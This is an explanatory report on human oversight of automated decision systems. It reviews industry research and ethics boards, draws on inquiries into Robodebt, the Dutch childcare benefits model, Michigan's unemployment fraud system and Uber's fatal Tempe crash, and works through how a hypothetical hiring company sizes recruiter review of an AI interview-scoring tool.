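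### What 161 studies of industry found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers the staff who try to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. It reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work with AI in industry, published from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two included controlled experiments. The literature therefore describes what staff experience much better than it shows which arrangements work.

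Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and the review's subject includes Microsoft's own practices. All nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, and they began their search with 45 papers they already knew. These ties could make them more sympathetic to industry or to their own field's conclusions. However, they also searched several databases, and much of what they report is unflattering to technology companies.

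Deng and colleagues found that, in studies from 2019 to 2022, AI ethics work usually depended on individual employees who cared about it. Developers discovered bias by accident or discussed it informally with colleagues, and some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. By contrast, studies from 2023 onwards describe AI ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers whose job includes testing for fairness. More companies have internal audits, steering committees and fixed procedures for documentation, and some judge staff partly on the quality of that documentation.

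Part of this change could come from differences in whom researchers interviewed. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought the field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. These were only their impressions, though, and a company can take ethics more seriously without giving reviewers more time.

More than 120 of the studies reported that staff lack the training or expertise for this work, and more than 120 reported that companies give it a lower priority than developing and launching AI. These are numbers of studies, not companies, and researchers who ask about obstacles will naturally hear about them. But the same complaints appear throughout the period, in studies of different industries and jobs, so they are unlikely to come from just a few unhappy teams.

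Poorly trained staff can wrongly conclude that an AI system is fair. In one of the reviewed studies, staff ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In another, people tried to remove bias by deleting the column recording sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other information, such as a career break or the name of a school. If the hiring company's staff made either mistake, its ethics board could receive a good test result for a biased system and reduce human checking because of it.

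According to Deng and colleagues, staff often lack the time and authority to test systems thoroughly. They have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, so they carry out only superficial checks. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees burn out, and others avoid the work because a different job offers more support. Start-ups have even fewer resources for this work. In finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to do it.

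Algorithm review boards remain rare. Deng and colleagues found that existing boards often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process, and recommend making named people responsible for the outcome and creating a way to escalate concerns. These recommendations seem sensible, but there are too few controlled studies to show how much they would improve human oversight. Most of the studies also concern older prediction systems, and hardly any examine the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Findings about a team that tests a credit model may not apply to one that releases an AI agent every few months.

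### How legal staff, engineers and ethics reviewers divide the decision

Often nobody decides the overall level of oversight, because each department handles only part of it. At the hiring company, a lawyer might write that a person must oversee the system effectively, and an engineer might add an "approve" button. The ethics board might then allow the project because it expects recruiters to listen to the recordings, while the head of recruitment sets a target of 300 files an hour. All four may believe they have done their part, but nobody has checked whether recruiters can meet that target and still listen to the recordings.

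Interviews suggest that such gaps are common. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that work in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Only three mentioned that their organisation had formed an AI council or steering committee. Thirteen said organisations were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks.

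The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the numbers do not measure how common these problems are across industry. The group included people in data analysis, cybersecurity, product design, marketing and customer support, but no lawyers. Deng and colleagues also note that few studies include legal teams, compliance officers, senior executives or the staff who buy software. Much of what researchers know about how lawyers influence the level of oversight therefore comes from the people they advise.

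Those people often describe difficulty translating between policy and engineering. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, engineers struggled to explain fairness test results to managers and compliance staff, and people with a background in law, ethics or design struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could follow. An engineer cannot tell from the instruction "Ensure meaningful review" whether to hide the score until the recruiter has listened to the recording. An engineer who reports that the transcription software has a word error rate of 12 per cent may not realise that the lawyer needs to know how many suitable applicants the company rejects because of those errors.

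Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tested a way to bring these groups together at a start-up with about ten people in development and related jobs. The company makes AI software that supports training and work in industry, which is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for stricter duties. Jarvers, who was the company's AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the Act, including some on human oversight and monitoring, and adapted them with the chief technology officer. In a workshop, three groups of staff compared the requirements with their current work, proposed ways to meet them and chose priorities. The researchers then followed the implementation of three requirements.

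Staff thought some requirements matched what they already wanted to do or were already doing, and saw the rest as administrative work. They prioritised requirements that helped users or made development easier, and tended to regard those meant to let someone verify their work as box-ticking. This attitude could especially weaken human oversight. A log of which recordings a recruiter played doesn't help the engineer who builds it and may not help the recruiter, but without it an auditor or ethics board would find it hard to detect reviews done in name only.

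The study covers one small company, whose governance officer was also the lead researcher. This gave him good access but also an interest in the workshop going well, which is partly why an outside researcher helped to run it. The team set aside requirements that mainly concerned the company's leaders, including resource allocation. That made sense for a workshop with developers, who do not control the budget, but it meant that the people who design the reviewer's screen did not discuss how many reviewers the company would pay for.

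A large company can give each group a formal role. At Meta, privacy lawyers advise on legal requirements during product reviews, and a board committee that meets at least four times a year oversees privacy and product compliance. The committee can assess whether the review process works as a whole, but with tens of thousands of reviews a year, it can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The product team and whoever wrote the rules therefore make most decisions about how closely people look at a product.

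Companies can also leave responsibility for oversight to each other. Ten of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance, and three regarded the provider or developer as accountable for a system. A company that uses a vendor's hiring system and takes this view may assume the vendor has made human review effective, while the vendor assumes the company will give recruiters enough time to do it. Under the AI Act, each would be responsible for part of the oversight. The information needed to judge that oversight is often divided between companies too. Deng and colleagues describe how a company that wants to test its model for bias may find that another company holds the personal data it needs.

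### The case for and against ethics boards

A board is most useful for questions that the law leaves open and no department has a reason to ask, such as whether the hiring company should score applicants on a video at all, or how many wrongful rejections would be too many. Because a board reviews successive projects, it may also notice that every team relies on human reviewers to catch its system's errors, and that the same six people do all the reviewing.

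Schuett and colleagues argue more modestly that a board is an extra layer of defence, which mostly supports or duplicates the work of others but is worth having when the stakes are high. That argument depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If the board relies on the project team's own test results, a mistake in those tests will mislead both.

Critics answer that a board can improve a company's reputation without changing what it does, which they call ethics washing. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a company sincerely sets up ethical review but the review loses influence as competition increases. Deadlines leave less time for discussion, ethics staff can only advise, and responsibility is spread over so many departments that no one acts on objections. The paper compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public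 documents and reports, which reveal open disputes better than they show how much reviewers influenced ordinary projects. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the complaints about time and authority in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

A powerless ethics board may do more harm than no board. Deng and colleagues draw on legal research into how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Companies created offices and procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good faith even where practices had not changed. An AI ethics board could protect a company in the same way. If an applicant complained about the hiring software, the company could point out that its board had approved the system, and a court might give that approval too much weight.

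A board also cannot speak for the people a system affects, because the company or the existing members choose who sits on it. Green's proposal for government algorithms, by contrast, would require approval from the public or an elected body. Adding a few applicants or patients to a board would bring in knowledge that its other members lack, but it would not amount to public consent, because the board or the company would still have picked them.

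Both sides of this argument rely on little evidence, because few boards publish their decisions. The best-known cases are public failures. When a board persuades a team to double its human checks, outsiders don't find out, so there may be many such boards or hardly any. Companies that describe their boards rarely say how many proposals the board received, changed or refused.

Even those counts would be hard to interpret, for the same reason that override rates are. A board that refuses two proposals in 100 may be lenient, or it may be strict enough that teams drop their worst ideas before applying. Conditions attached to half of all projects may be demanding, or may just repeat the same sentence about "appropriate human oversight". Boards would provide more information by publishing the conditions and later checking whether teams had met them. If the hiring company's board required recruiters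 to listen to every recording with poor sound, it could use the logs six months later to count how many they had played.

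## Inquiries into cases where oversight failed

Organisations choose what to publish about their ethics boards, but an official inquiry can demand their emails and call their staff as witnesses. Official findings on failures in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arizona help to show what the law required in each case, how complex the system was, who checked it inside the organisation, what the front-line reviewer could see and change, and what stopped it.

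### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with tax records, which gave income for a whole year, to find those who had under-reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme, now known as Robodebt, spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the amount a person had reported, the department asked them to show that their report was right. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

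Suppose a woman was unemployed for half a year, correctly reported no earnings, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000, and the department asks her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

An organisation can fail at oversight even when the system is very simple. Robodebt used no AI, and a person could have found its mistake with basic arithmetic.

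The legal problem was also clear early. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the law allowed averaging only in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, staff used it fairly rarely, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. In 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". That year Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but this result should have stopped the project until someone had explained it.

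A manager at Human Services removed "averaging" and similar words from a draft briefing for the minister. The proposal went to a cabinet committee in March 2015, and the committee approved it with a statement that the department would not change how it assessed income.

### What Robodebt's staff could change

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains that a compliance officer used to take part in every investigation. Human Services ran the new scheme, Robodebt, manually from July 2015 and moved it online a year later. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that removing people allowed the department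 to start as many cases in a week as it previously had in a year.

The staff who still saw individual cases had little influence. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process missed information she needed to calculate a debt properly. She told her supervisor, a help desk, an assistant director and a director, and in January 2017 she emailed the head of the department. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

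Managers also had a warning from their own pilot in mid-2015. About 60 per cent of the 2,600 people in it did not respond when the department tried to contact them, a much higher share than the budget had assumed. People who did not respond could not correct the average, so the scheme was bound to produce many wrong debts. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager told them it would not go forward.

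After heavy public criticism, the minister for human services added a manual step in early 2017 that had to take place before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This formally increased human oversight, but averaging itself was unlawful, and an officer who checked each case against the department's rules could not change those rules.

The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of Robodebt's averaging process broke social security law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and the government ended it in 2020, more than five years after the first legal warning. The New Daily (2023) reports 433,000 victims and more than A$750 million wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

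### The corruption findings of 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside body that investigates federal agencies, could have stopped Robodebt in 2017. It examined the scheme that year and concluded in April that the scheme was operating in line with the law. The Department of Human Services, which had paused the scheme, then resumed it.

Officials at Social Services sent the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice together with newer, more favourable advice. They said the 2014 advice concerned an earlier version of the proposal. The Royal Commission found that this was false, and that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014, which would have exposed the falsehood.

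In March 2026, after an investigation with more than 40 witnesses, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial. It found that the other four people it investigated, including the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

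The Ombudsman had authority and legal expertise, but relied on documents and explanations from the officials under investigation. An ethics board that sees only a project team's summary has the same weakness. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on agencies to assist the Ombudsman and a log of all communications during an investigation. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and considers them sufficient to prevent similar conduct. These recommendations would not by themselves ensure that compliance officers get an answer when they write to the head of their department.

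### The Dutch benefits model, where staff decided every case

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency used a risk model to select which rent and childcare benefit applications staff should check. The model weighed several indicators, and each month the agency sent staff the applications with the highest risk of error. An employee then compared each one with the legal requirements and decided what to pay, so there was a person in the loop for every selected application.

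According to Dienst Toeslagen's own study of this manual work, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected nearly 93,000 applications. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. Applicants lodged 3,700 objections, about one for every 25 selected applications, and 334 appeals.

A high rate of cuts could mean that the model was good at finding errors, or that staff were suspicious of anyone it selected. To test the second explanation, the agency compared 1,200 cases the model had selected with 1,200 selected in other ways. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. Staff had telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, more often in the model's cases (140 times, compared with 83).

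However, staff often gave people little chance to respond, regardless of how the agency had selected them. In the childcare sample from the model, staff sent a reminder to only 71 of the 221 people who did not fully answer a letter asking for information. In the comparison group, they sent 14 reminders in 197 such cases. The study counts a missing reminder as a disadvantage because staff then went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit.

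The agency's own employees examined the files, although two outside professors validated the method and results. The employees recorded which steps staff had taken but did not judge whether the decisions were right. The comparison group for rent benefit also proved unsuitable. The study therefore gives some evidence that the model did not make staff harsher, but it cannot show how many people lost money they were entitled to.

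Much of the unfairness arose before any employee opened a file. In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the agency had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the model. It later fined the tax service €2.7 million, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias. An employee who handled every file correctly could not have noticed this bias, because detecting it required comparing the selected applications with those not selected, which she never saw.

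The Dutch data protection authority and affected parents had trouble finding out what the tax service was doing. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the regulator's chairman said the tax service had misled it several times. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

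The model explains only part of this. Of the more than 80,000 people selected, the agency has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the wider affair. The government has since accepted that officials applied the rules too strictly. The agency's managers shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with the GDPR.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The computer system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud was "designed to operate without human oversight", according to Bridge Michigan. The outlet reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims as having received improper payments, and many had to pay money back.

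State reviews later found high error rates. Michigan Public (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the fraud findings in one review were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described a review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had examined in 2017. At that rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings would be wrong. The two reviews may have covered different kinds of cases, so the lower figure does not show that the system had improved.

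Even at the lower error rate, properly re-examining ten randomly chosen findings would almost certainly have exposed the problem, since the chance of seeing no mistakes was about 1 in 600. The agency could have done this in a day or two before sending out accusations, without better reviewers or a more advanced method.

Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, said that running a fully automated system of this kind violated federal law. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. Bridge Michigan also reports that a later audit found the agency had removed fraud controls from the same system during the pandemic, which may have been an overcorrection after it had accused too many people.

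### The Uber test car and its single operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show. The table shows the last seconds before the crash, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

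| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| About 2 | Last moment when full braking could stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

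The software classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber had switched off the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

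The design relied on the operator in an emergency, but the software recognised the emergency too late for her to stop the car, so she had to notice the danger herself. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier by installing a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The investigators found that this made the remaining operator's job harder, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put her phone away.

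Uber could have found out that operators were not paying attention, because each car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times. On her last trip she looked down for nearly a third of the time, and Transport Topics reported that she did so 23 times in the final three minutes.

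Arizona's rules required little more than a person who could direct the car if necessary. Uber did not have to apply for permission or submit a plan for keeping operators attentive, and its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and added a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

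### Comparing the causes

| Case | Front-line check | Why it did not prevent the harm | What stopped the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None online in 2016, then a manual step | Staff could not change an unlawful rule | Government legal advice and a court ruling |
| Dutch benefits | Staff decided every selected case | They could not see bias in the selection | Managers, over breaches of privacy law |
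| Michigan | None, by design | Nobody checked before the agency accused people | Reforms agreed in 2017 |
| Uber | One operator in each car | She was distracted and supervisors rarely checked | Uber halted testing after the death |

Lack of authority was a serious problem at Robodebt because officers could work on individual cases, but only senior officials and ministers could abandon averaging. Dutch staff had full authority over each application but no say in how the model chose them. The Uber operator could take control of the car at any time. Giving reviewers the power to override an output would therefore have made little difference in these three cases.

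Ignored legal advice explains much of Robodebt, but it doesn't explain the Uber crash, because Arizona had few rules for such testing. A lawyer who checked Uber's testing against state law could have approved the change to one operator. An internal safety review or an ethics board would have had more reason to object if it knew how rarely supervisors watched the recordings.

The car's operator had a few seconds at most to react, while agencies in the benefit cases had weeks or months to check before they took money from anyone. Opacity mattered most in the Netherlands, where parents could not learn why officials doubted them.

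The evidence on targets is less direct, because none of these findings describes a rule that penalised staff for each override. The pressure was mostly on the people who designed the process, who wanted budget savings in Australia and more cars on the road in Arizona, but it also reached front-line staff. SBS reports that a taskforce found that intimidating leaders at Human Services made employees feel unable to raise risks, and that colleagues often saw criticism as a delay to government policy.

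Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money also had to do much of the checking. They had to find old payslips and prove that an average was wrong. The pilot had already shown that most might not reply, and a lack of reply is not evidence that an agency's calculation is correct.

### Who got the blame

The accident investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Their chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

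Both views are reasonable. The operator broke a clear rule, and streaming a show goes well beyond letting her mind wander. But people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones. The company could expect that others were doing the same, but it still removed the second person.

At Human Services, the taskforce found that some senior staff delegated large and unsustainable amounts of work to junior employees and then deflected accountability. The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission could trace responsibility beyond the junior staff because they had drafts and emails showing who had known about the legal advice and who had changed the wording. An organisation that keeps only a log of its reviewers' clicks will have far more evidence against the reviewers than against the managers who set up their work.

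### Why inquiries cannot show how often oversight fails

No front-line reviewer stopped the system in any of these cases. This is weaker evidence against human review than it may seem, because it follows largely from how cases reach an inquiry. If Colleen Taylor's supervisor had taken her warning to the minister and the department had dropped averaging in 2016, Robodebt would have been a much smaller scandal and might never have led to a Royal Commission.

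Pressure to save money, overworked staff and managers who dislike bad news are common in large organisations, including many whose systems work well. An inquiry can trace how these conditions led to a particular failure, but it has no group of successful projects for comparison. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes an early warning look more decisive than it may have seemed among hundreds of other emails.

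Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The investigators reconstructed one trip in detail, but their report does not establish on how many of the others the operator was looking at a phone, or how often an attentive operator braked for a pedestrian the software had misjudged. Uber could have estimated both by reviewing a random sample of its recordings. The Dutch agency did something similar when it compared the model's cases with other checks and found that staff had sent few reminders in both groups. An inquiry that examined only the model's cases could easily have blamed the model for the lack of reminders.

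## Combining law, complexity and ethics review in one decision

Suppose the company that scores recorded job interviews hires in Ireland and the United Kingdom and receives 2,000 applications a day, and its system marks 300 applicants as suitable and 1,700 as unsuitable. Suppose it also has an ethics board and six recruiters to check the results.

The managers have to ask whether they need the system before they decide how to oversee it. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) gives this advice to American agencies that pay public benefits, because avoiding an unsuitable algorithm limits harm more effectively than supervising it. The managers want the system because it should save recruiters' time, but they can't tell whether it will until they know how long the checks take.

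### Writing down who does what

The company documents its plan with a template from Gaube and colleagues. The first part describes the task, the system and its known faults, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The second describes the purpose, tools, staff and reporting lines of real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The third sets out how staff at each of these layers monitor the system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene.

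The researchers completed the template for a similar hiring system and found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Their example has other gaps. Technicians and compliance officers can both stop the scoring module, but the form doesn't specify which results require them to. The hiring manager must decide whether each applicant's score is usable, and is also responsible for filling the job quickly. The form lists limited time as a risk but not the number of hours available. The company therefore adds to the form the minutes per file, the hours available, and the result at which one named person must stop the system.

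More detailed questions are available from Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, who worked with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They divide the EU AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions are meant for providers of software that assesses CVs with another company's language model, but the hiring company can put many of them to its vendor. These are especially relevant:

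- At which stage does a person check the output, and what does she know about each applicant?
- Can the deployer realistically carry out the checks that the provider leaves to it?
- When should recruiters not use the system at all?
- Can the system withhold a score when it is very uncertain?
- If someone stops the system, what happens to the applicants it has already scored?

The last question is easy to forget. If the company discovers a fault on Thursday, stopping the system does not help people rejected on Tuesday, so the company needs a way to find and reopen their files.

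### The legal minimum

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the GDPR's three exceptions for automated decisions, and none suits the company's Irish rejections. The company knows of no law that permits automating these rejections. It would struggle to show that automation is necessary when recruiters could assess the recordings, and consent would mean little if applicants who refused lost their chance of a job. The company therefore plans for a person to take a real part in every Irish rejection.

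According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A recruiter should therefore be able to take account of a microphone that failed halfway through an answer, and would need to do more than confirm that the score is below the cut-off.

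UK law allows automatic rejections with safeguards such as a right to contest them, so the legal minimum for human oversight is much lower for British applicants than for Irish ones, even when they apply for the same job.

### When the law requires review but nobody can check the score

Because the system gives no reasons for its scores, the company has four options.

The organisation can ask the vendor for more information, but the vendor may not have it. Punzi and colleagues explain that a vendor who builds on another company's model is entitled to only part of the documentation that the model's developer keeps for regulators, and that trade secrets can restrict access further. The vendor can negotiate for more. The organisation could also have the model generate explanations of its scores, but these may be unreliable.

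The second option is simpler software that matches keywords. It is comparatively transparent because a recruiter can see which required terms are missing, but it may reject people who describe the right experience in different words.

Third, the recruiter can ignore the score and assess the applicant from the recording. This is practical here because the recording is short and easy to understand, but it would not work for a fraud score based on thousands of transactions. If neither the vendor nor a simpler model can make such a score possible to check, the organisation should take the fourth option, which is not to use the system for decisions that the law requires a person to review.

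The company chooses the third option. A recruiter sees the transcript beside the recording, listens to the main answers and compares them with the job requirements. This takes about three minutes. She also needs to know which faults to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. The company therefore tells recruiters to compare the transcript with the recording where the sound is worst.

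### When the law allows automation but the ethics board objects

The ethics board opposes automatic rejections in the UK because the legal safeguards depend on applicants suspecting a mistake, and someone whose transcript was garbled has no way of knowing that it was.

At first the board also asks for about 30 other measures. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, saw similar behaviour in 11 pilot training sessions for ethics reviewers, engineers, students and policymakers. People in the role of reviewers sometimes chose dozens of measures and struggled to judge which were feasible, so the trainers set a limit of eight. These are informal observations, but a limit makes sense for a real board too, because a project team with 30 conditions will probably choose the easiest ones to meet. The hiring company's board settles on four:

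- A recruiter decides every rejection in both countries.
- Recruiters record their own judgement before they see the score.
- The system gives no score if the sound is too poor for a reliable transcript.
- The company tests its recruiters before the launch and stops using the scores if they miss too many errors.

The managers could accept the first condition or overrule the board and record why. They could also simplify the system so that it rejects only people who fail a published yes-or-no requirement, or give up the software. The company's directors should make this choice, because the head of recruitment would have to pay for the extra checks.

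The managers might be able to answer the board's objection with evidence, but not by showing that the law permits the use. If a pilot showed that applicants with garbled transcripts usually noticed and appealed, the safeguards would be stronger than the board assumes. The managers have no such evidence, so the directors accept the condition. The board also has to give reasons. Prégent and Grinbaum let reviewers conclude that a use should be restricted or abandoned if they explain why the available measures would not be enough.

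### When the board asks for more review than staff can do

The table compares three plans, assuming that each recruiter works seven and a half hours a day on nothing else and that 85 of the 1,700 rejected applicants are suitable.

| Files checked | Number a day | Hours | Recruiters | Wrongful rejections among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 2,000 | 100 | 13.3 | 85 |
| Every rejection | 1,700 | 85 | 11.3 | 85 |
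| One application in ten, at random | 200 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 or 9 |

Full review therefore takes about 13 recruiters, which means employing 16 if each is away one working day in six. Checking only the rejections saves 15 hours and loses little, because interviews should reveal any candidates the system overrated.

The sample is mainly useful for measuring the system's error rate. Over 20 working days it would include about 3,400 rejections, enough to estimate a 5 per cent error rate to within about three-quarters of a percentage point, if the recruiters recognise the errors.

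The choice of software also affects how many reviewers an organisation needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 2,000 applications a day and three minutes per review, that would be about 39 hours of reviewing a day compared with 30. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

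The board wants a recruiter to decide every rejection, which takes 85 hours a day, but six recruiters have only 45. If the company simply gave them all 1,700 files, each file would get about a minute and a half, and the review would probably become nominal. The company could instead:

- hire more recruiters
- accept fewer applications
- use the score for fewer decisions
- switch to a simpler system
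- do without the software.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn agencies to be extremely cautious about adopting a system if they lack the staff to oversee it in the long term. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they can't review decisions in time. This presumption suits benefits better than hiring, because the company can't interview everyone. But the company can hold rejection letters until a recruiter has decided, and stop accepting applications when the queue exceeds five days' work.

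The company combines a simpler check with extra staff. The job requires a certificate, which 600 of the 2,000 applicants don't have. Applicants now answer a question about it on the application form, learn immediately if they don't qualify, and can correct a wrong answer. The system had marked all 600 as unsuitable, so 1,100 rejections remain, which take 55 hours to review. With two more recruiters, the company has 60 hours a day, which leaves five for rechecks and appeals.

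Without the AI, recruiters could assess all 1,400 remaining recordings in 70 hours. The system saves them only the 15 hours they would have spent on the 300 people it invites, and rechecks and appeals use up to five of those hours. Most of the saving the managers expected depended on nobody checking the rejections. If the licence costs more per day than ten hours of recruiters' time, they should drop the system. Suppose it costs less and they go ahead.

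### Testing the review before the launch

The company prepares 500 recordings of applicants the system has rejected. Experienced recruiters have assessed them without seeing the scores and consider 100 of the applicants suitable. The eight recruiters who will do the reviews divide the recordings among themselves and spend about three hours each assessing them. The screen shows the score from the start for half the recordings, and only after the recruiter has recorded her own judgement for the rest. The company decides in advance that recruiters must catch at least half of the wrongful rejections.

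| | Wrongful rejections caught | Correct rejections changed |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown first | 15 of 50 | 4 of 200 |
| Own judgement first | 30 of 50 | 6 of 200 |

Only the second arrangement passes. The result is hypothetical, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which people were less influenced by wrong recommendations when they made their own judgement before seeing them. With 50 cases, the true catch rate could be between about 46 and 72 per cent, so the company has to keep testing after launch.

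At these rates, recruiters would invite 51 of the 85 suitable applicants the system rejects each day, along with about 30 people it was right to reject. Total errors would fall from 85 to about 64 a day. If recruiters saw the score first, they would invite only 25 or 26 of the 85. The company must also keep about 80 interview places free each day for the people recruiters invite, or their decisions would have no effect.

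### The chosen level and what would change it

The company decides that a recruiter will review every rejection before the letter goes out. She has an average of three minutes per file but can take longer over a difficult one. She sees the score last and can invite the applicant without asking a manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers train on cases known to be wrong and that overrides not harm their careers when they have a throughput target. The company therefore trains recruiters on the trial files and removes files per hour from their appraisals.

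A technician monitors scores and overrides across groups of applicants. If recruiters keep reversing rejections of people with the same accent, the vendor has to correct the transcription software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a similar problem in a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Someone with authority over the system should correct it, instead of leaving front-line staff to adjust each case.

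The company agrees in advance what would make it reconsider:

- If recruiters catch fewer than 40 per cent of planted errors in a month, the technician stops the scoring and recruiters assess applicants without it.
- If the vendor changes the model, the company repeats the trial before using the new version.
- If the licence and the checks cost more than the system saves, the company stops using it.
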